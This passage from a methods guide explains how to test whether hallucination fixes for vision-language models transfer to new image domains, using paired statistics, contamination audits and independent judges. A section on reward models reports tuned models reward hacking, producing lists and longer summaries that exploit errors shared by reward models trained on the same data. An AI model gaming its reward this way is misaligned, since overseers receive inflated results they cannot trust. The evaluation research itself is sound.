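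A testable claim about transfer specifies the failure, the measure, the task and both domains. "The method reduces hallucination" is too vague. For example, a team might claim that tuning LLaVA on preference pairs about COCO photographs lowers the share of its detailed descriptions that mention an absent object, both for COCO photographs and for street scenes from another collection. The prompt and length limit would be the same in both domains.

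The test should introduce one kind of domain shift at a time. If the street scenes also come with a shorter prompt and a different list of objects, any of the three changes could explain a smaller gain. Differences in labelling are the easiest to overlook, because two collections rarely follow the same rules about which objects to label. Ideally, the same annotators label both sets of images under the same rules. A combined test is worthwhile after the separate ones, because two shifts together can do more damage than either alone.

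Data from the new domain has to stay out of every step before the final test. Le and colleagues used no examples from the target datasets to train the weak teacher, produce its labels or tune the student's reward score. The same rule should apply to less obvious choices, such as when to stop training, how strongly to apply the method and which of several versions to keep. Researchers can make all these choices using held-out images from the original domain, then test once on the new one.

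Researchers should report results on both the old and new domains, because a gain on new images may come with a loss on old ones. The net transfer score subtracts this loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tunes a model on COCO photographs. The untuned and tuned models then describe the same 1,000 photographs, 500 from COCO that were not used in tuning and 500 from a new source. All numbers in this example are invented.

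| | Home domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucination, before | 250 | 200 |
| Fixed by tuning | 110 | 60 |
| Newly broken | 35 | 40 |
| Captions with a hallucination, after | 175 | 180 |
| Gain (percentage points) | 15 | 4 |
| 95% interval | 10.5 to 19.5 | 0.1 to 7.9 |

The intervals come from a formula for paired data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference between two models on each item and then the standard error of those differences. Here the difference is 1 for a fixed caption, −1 for a newly broken one and 0 for the rest. With $F$ fixed and $B$ broken captions among $n$ images,

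$$\text{gain} = \frac{F-B}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{F+B-\frac{(F-B)^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \text{gain} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}.$$

For the home domain, the standard error is $\sqrt{145 - 11.25}/500$, or 2.3 points. For the new domain, it is $\sqrt{100-0.8}/500$, or 2.0 points.

Pairing the results narrows the interval for the new domain because the same photographs tend to be difficult for both models. If the team had kept only the totals, 200 and 180, it would have had to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of images, and the interval would have been −2.0 to 10.0.

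To find out whether the gain shrank, the team has to compare the two gains directly. It isn't enough that one interval is far from zero and the other barely excludes it. The two domains use different images, so their errors are independent and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.31^2 + 1.99^2} = 3.05$. The gains differ by 11 points, with an interval of about 5 to 17, so the gain is almost certainly smaller in the new domain.

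It is less clear whether there was any gain in the new domain. The McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes/no outcomes, uses only the 100 captions that changed. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 if tuning were equally likely to fix a caption or break one. The exact version gives $p = 0.057$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.046. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They found the exact version too cautious, because its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7% when the target was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which stayed below 5% in every scenario and detected real differences more often. Still, the evidence for a gain is weak, because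 the result falls below 0.05 under one version and not the other.

### How many images the test needs

Five hundred images are too few to detect a 4-point gain reliably. Miller gives a formula for the number needed. In this case, if tuning changes the verdict on a share $c$ of the captions and the true gain is $\delta$, a test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gain) needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, c}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.20}{0.04^2} \approx 980$$

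images. With 500, the team would get a significant result only about half the time, even if the true gain were exactly 4 points. A non-significant result would therefore say little about whether the mitigation had transferred. Comparing two gains takes more data still. At the rates in the table, detecting a 5-point difference between domains would need about 1,460 images in each.

A team without pilot data can't know $c$ in advance, but it can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Comparisons of many pairs of language models show that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's score. With a starting rate of 40%, the variance is 0.24 instead of 0.20, which raises the requirement to about 1,180 images. This estimate is probably cautious, because a lightly tuned model may differ less from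 its starting point than two unrelated models differ from each other.

Questions about the same photograph are not independent. POPE has six questions per photograph, and a dark or cluttered picture can spoil all six answers. If those answers have a correlation of 0.2, the variance doubles, and 3,000 questions carry only as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The usual solution is to compute the confidence interval by resampling whole photographs instead of single questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this and also calculates sample sizes.

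### Repeated captions and repeated training

Some captions would have changed even without tuning, because a model that samples its words at random writes a different description each time. Wang separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of test questions:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between answers to the same question}.$$

Rerunning the test with new random seeds on the same 500 photographs shows only how much the result varies with the seed. If a team reports the spread over five such runs as its error margin, that margin doesn't include how much the result could change with a different set of 500 photographs.

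Averaging several captions per image still helps, because it shrinks the second part. Each image's difference is then the change in the share of its captions that contain a hallucination, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of these differences across images. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

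A claim about a mitigation method, rather than one trained model, needs an interval calculated across repeated training runs. The intervals in the worked example apply to one tuned model, and another run of the same recipe might have produced a better or worse one. Suppose three training runs gain 2, 4 and 6 points in the new domain. The mean is 4 and its standard error is 1.15. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval is −1 to 9.

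### Less room to improve

A gain can shrink in a new domain because the mitigation works less well there or because the untuned model made fewer errors there to begin with. In the example, the untuned model hallucinated in 50% of its captions in the original domain and 40% in the new one.

One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to calculate how often tuning repaired faulty captions and how often it damaged good ones. In the original domain, it repaired 110 of 250 faulty captions (44%) and damaged 35 of 250 good ones (14%). In the new domain, the repair rate fell to 30% (60 of 200 faulty captions), while the damage rate hardly changed, at 13% (40 of 300 good ones).

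If the home rates had held in the new domain, tuning would have repaired 88 captions and damaged 42, a gain of 9.2 points. The different starting point alone could therefore account for 5.8 points of the 11-point difference between the two gains. The other 5.2 points reflect worse performance, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10. There is strong evidence that the gain shrank, but only borderline evidence that the mitigation itself worked less well.

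This calculation is reliable only when the starting rates are fairly close. In a domain where 5% of captions are faulty, the same two rates would predict a rise to 16%, which is implausible because good captions in such an easy domain are probably harder to spoil.

### The recovered share

A stronger check is to apply the same mitigation using training data from the new domain and see how much can be gained there. The recovered share is

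$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{gain in the new domain after training at home}}{\text{gain in the new domain after training there}}.$$

Ding and colleagues' attention correction is one of the few methods with the necessary data. The table shows the recovered share for all three models in both directions, with F1 gains in brackets.

| Model | Trained on COCO, tested on Objects365 | Trained on Objects365, tested on COCO |
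|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 98% (7.80 of 7.94) | 121% (9.27 of 7.66) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82% (8.81 of 10.78) | 122% (9.44 of 7.74) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% (8.96 of 9.10) | 107% (7.93 of 7.42) |

Shares above 100% are possible because training on the target domain doesn't guarantee the best result. Objects365 seems to have been the better training set for this method. The comparison is fairest when both training sets are the same size and use the same training settings.

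In the invented example, suppose a version trained on the new domain lowers the number of hallucinating captions there from 200 to 150, a gain of 10 points. The recovered share is then 40%, so most of the available gain failed to transfer. If the target-trained version gained only 5 points, the share would be 80%, and the small transferred gain would mostly reflect limited room for improvement. The 40% figure is very uncertain because, even if the 10 points were exact, the interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points for the transferred gain would allow any share from 1% to 79%. Resampling the images and recomputing both gains each time gives a proper interval for the share.

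The ratio also becomes meaningless when the target-trained gain is close to zero. The "performance gap recovered" metric in weak-to-strong training has the same problem. A high ratio doesn't prove that the intended improvement transferred, since a bias towards "yes" can transfer too.

### Controls for length, coverage and use of the image

A transfer test also needs to report a coverage score and the average caption length in both domains, before and after the mitigation, to check whether the model is just describing less.

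Ding and colleagues' caption results show why both domains matter. Their correction lowered CHAIR per object from 16.4% to 9.2% on Flickr30k and from 5.7% to 5.2% on COCO. Recall of the objects in the images also fell, from 86.6% to 83.3% on Flickr30k and from 56.4% to 55.1% on COCO. If recall tracks the number of correct mentions, then for every 1,000 correct mentions before the correction, the Flickr30k captions lost about 39 correct and 99 false mentions, while the COCO captions lost about 23 correct and 7 false ones. On COCO, the correction therefore removed about three correct mentions for each false one, even though CHAIR improved.

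Researchers can also compare the models at equal coverage by prompting the untuned model for shorter descriptions until it mentions as many of the annotated objects as the tuned model does. If the two models' hallucination rates are then about the same, tuning achieved no more than asking for shorter descriptions would have.

For preference tuning, another control is a model trained on the same preference pairs without the images, as in the mDPO study. This control is most informative when tested in both the original and the new domain. If it improves a lot in the original domain but little in the new one, it has probably learned regularities specific to the original data.

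### Checking for overlap

An image that appears in both training and test data can make a new domain look easier than it is. If the image was in the vision-language model's original training data, it may raise the score both before and after mitigation, so its effect on the measured gain partly cancels. An image in the preference pairs can raise only the score after mitigation, which would inflate the gain. Preference datasets are also small enough to search completely, so the search for duplicates should start there.

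Comparing files finds exact copies but misses resized or cropped ones. Most audits therefore use an image encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The audit flags a test image if its similarity to any training image exceeds a threshold.

In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three general benchmarks with three common training collections in this way. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, they flagged up to 84% of a benchmark's images as matching a training image. They then had GPT-4 check whether the matching image's captions were enough to answer the benchmark's question, and found that they were for up to 33%. The second figure is more relevant, because a familiar image helps most when the training text also contains the answer.

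The flagged share depends heavily on the encoder and threshold. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, June 2026) compared SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. The team set each encoder's threshold to flag only 1% of a sample of the figures when comparing them with the rest of the collection. One encoder flagged 19 of SLAKE's images (19.8%), and the other flagged 4 (4.2%).

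The first encoder also flagged 4.9% of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark used as a clean reference, while the second flagged 0.9%. That 4.9% is higher than the share of SLAKE that the second encoder flagged. Neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs, but these controls are too easy because a general-purpose encoder produces similar representations for two chest X-rays taken from the same angle, even if they show different patients.

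Xu and colleagues looked at all 20 images that either encoder had flagged. At most one was a duplicate, and the other 19 showed the same view of a different patient. The flagged images gave the models no consistent advantage, since some models assigned slightly higher probabilities to the correct answers to questions about them and others slightly lower. The audit had found that SLAKE resembles the published figures, not that its images had leaked. This resemblance still matters for a transfer test because the "new" domain may not be very new.

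A careful audit would use two encoders, include a clean benchmark of the same kind of image, and have someone look at the flagged pairs. The team can then report the gain with and without the flagged images. If the two figures are close, the exact threshold for flagging matters little.

When a developer hasn't released the training data, researchers can't search it for items similar to the test set, but they can look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) shuffle the options of multiple-choice questions, or translate captions into Chinese and back before asking the model to fill in a missing word. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the altered version. To validate the method, they added test items to LLaVA's training data, which raised its accuracy on ScienceQA from 61.4% to about 70%.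 Shuffling the options then lowered that accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but hardly affected the model trained without the test items.

Shuffling revealed the leak but removed only about a third of the inflation. The test also responds to ordinary familiarity with a domain. LLaVA's usual training data includes COCO captions, and when Song and colleagues removed them, the drop on altered COCO captions shrank from 3.2 points to 0.6. They also found that some leakage probably came from text-only training, before the models had seen any images, so an image search alone would miss it.

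Behavioural tests also need a control model. Xu and colleagues tried four methods for detecting memorised questions. Two of them gave the same positive result for BLIP-2, an older model with no known medical training, as for the models suspected of memorisation, because they were detecting easy questions instead.

Photographs taken after the model's release avoid most of these problems, but editing old ones is easier. Yang and colleagues used an image generator to add or remove objects or extend the background, then had a second model check that the original answer was still right. These edits reduce overlap, but some also make the questions harder, so a lower score on the edited version doesn't by itself prove memorisation.

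### Why reward models trained on the same data share errors

Many studies use a model to judge the answers, and a judge that shares the training signal's errors will overstate the gain. The risk is greatest when the judge is a reward model trained on the same preference data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this on text tasks. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the mid-sized models trained on helpfulness data, accuracy averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

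Despite their similar accuracy, the reward models scored other answers very differently. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they scored one another's choices higher than models from other runs did. The preference data doesn't settle how to score unusual answers, so those scores depend on what each model learned in pretraining, which is the same for models from the same run.

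Averaging the scores of reward models from different pretraining runs helped but didn't solve the problem. Summaries chosen by five such models beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. But reinforcement learning against the more varied groups still produced answers that all the members scored too highly. About half of the answers tuned for helpfulness became lists, although only 8% of the answers in the training pairs were lists. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length. All five members had trained on the same pairs and made the same errors on unfamiliar answers.

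Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they changed the judge. They first evaluated the tuned models with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data. They then prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model they hadn't trained on that data, to compare answers. Under PaLM 2, win rates fell as the tuned models moved further from their starting point. Some of this damage didn't show up in the T5 evaluation, probably because the T5 judge shared the errors that the tuned models were exploiting.

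### Choosing a judge

Avoiding shared training data is necessary but not enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make mistakes on the same preference pairs. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main group had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, and a correlation of 0.21. That makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

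Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate (91% to 93%), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Part of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since every accurate judge will appear to make the same mistake on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference to the ten open judges, but such errors would matter more for judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels.

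Errors were almost uncorrelated between the strong and weak judges (0.07), so combining the two groups gave more independent information. But a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a vote of the mixed group (93.3% to 91.5%). Independence is therefore useful for checking a result, but it doesn't make up for a lack of accuracy. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to make errors on the same items.

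Several judges' votes on one caption shouldn't count as separate observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, the difference between two systems was significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the test used one observation per item. With ten judges, the worked example would still have 500 observations, one per image, not 5,000.

A judge can also get worse in the new domain, which looks exactly like failed transfer. Suppose it flags a share $s$ of the captions that contain a hallucination and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. If these rates are the same before and after tuning, then

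$$\text{measured gain} = (s-f) \times \text{true gain}.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ in the original domain, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. If $s$ falls to 0.7 and $f$ rises to 0.2 when the judge scores the new images, the same gain is measured as 5. A team could conclude that over a third of the gain was lost, even though the mitigation transferred perfectly.

To correct for this, people need to label a sample of captions in each domain, from both the untuned and the tuned model. Captions from both models are needed because tuning can change which errors remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, by accepting wrong answers they would also have given. It recommends checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

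The judge should have had no part in tuning, either as a reward model or as the labeller of the preference pairs, which rules out some common combinations. For example, GPT-4V labelled the VLFeedback pairs used for mDPO, and GPT-4 grades MMHal-Bench, so mDPO's higher score on that benchmark could partly reflect preferences shared by these closely related models. Its lower hallucination rate on AMBER is more reliable evidence because that measure relies on annotated objects.

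### Which results support which conclusions

The conclusions below apply only to the kind of shift the team tested, and only if people have checked the judge in both domains.

| Result | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gains are similar, the interval for their difference is narrow, and coverage holds steady in both domains | The gain transfers |
| The gain is clearly smaller in the new domain, and a target-trained version gains much more there | Transfer is partial, or has failed if the transferred gain is near zero |
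| Both the transferred and the target-trained version gain little in the new domain | There was little room for this method to improve, so the test can't show failed transfer |
| Hallucination falls in both domains, but no further than in equally brief captions from the untuned model | The model learned to say less |
| A version tuned without images gains as much in both domains | The gain transfers but doesn't come from better use of the image |
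| A judge trained on the same preferences reports a gain, but people and independent judges do not | The model has overfitted to the preference data or to the judge |
| The interval for the new domain includes both zero and the full home gain | The test is inconclusive and needs more images |
| The gain disappears without the flagged overlapping images | Familiar images may explain the gain, and the test needs new ones |
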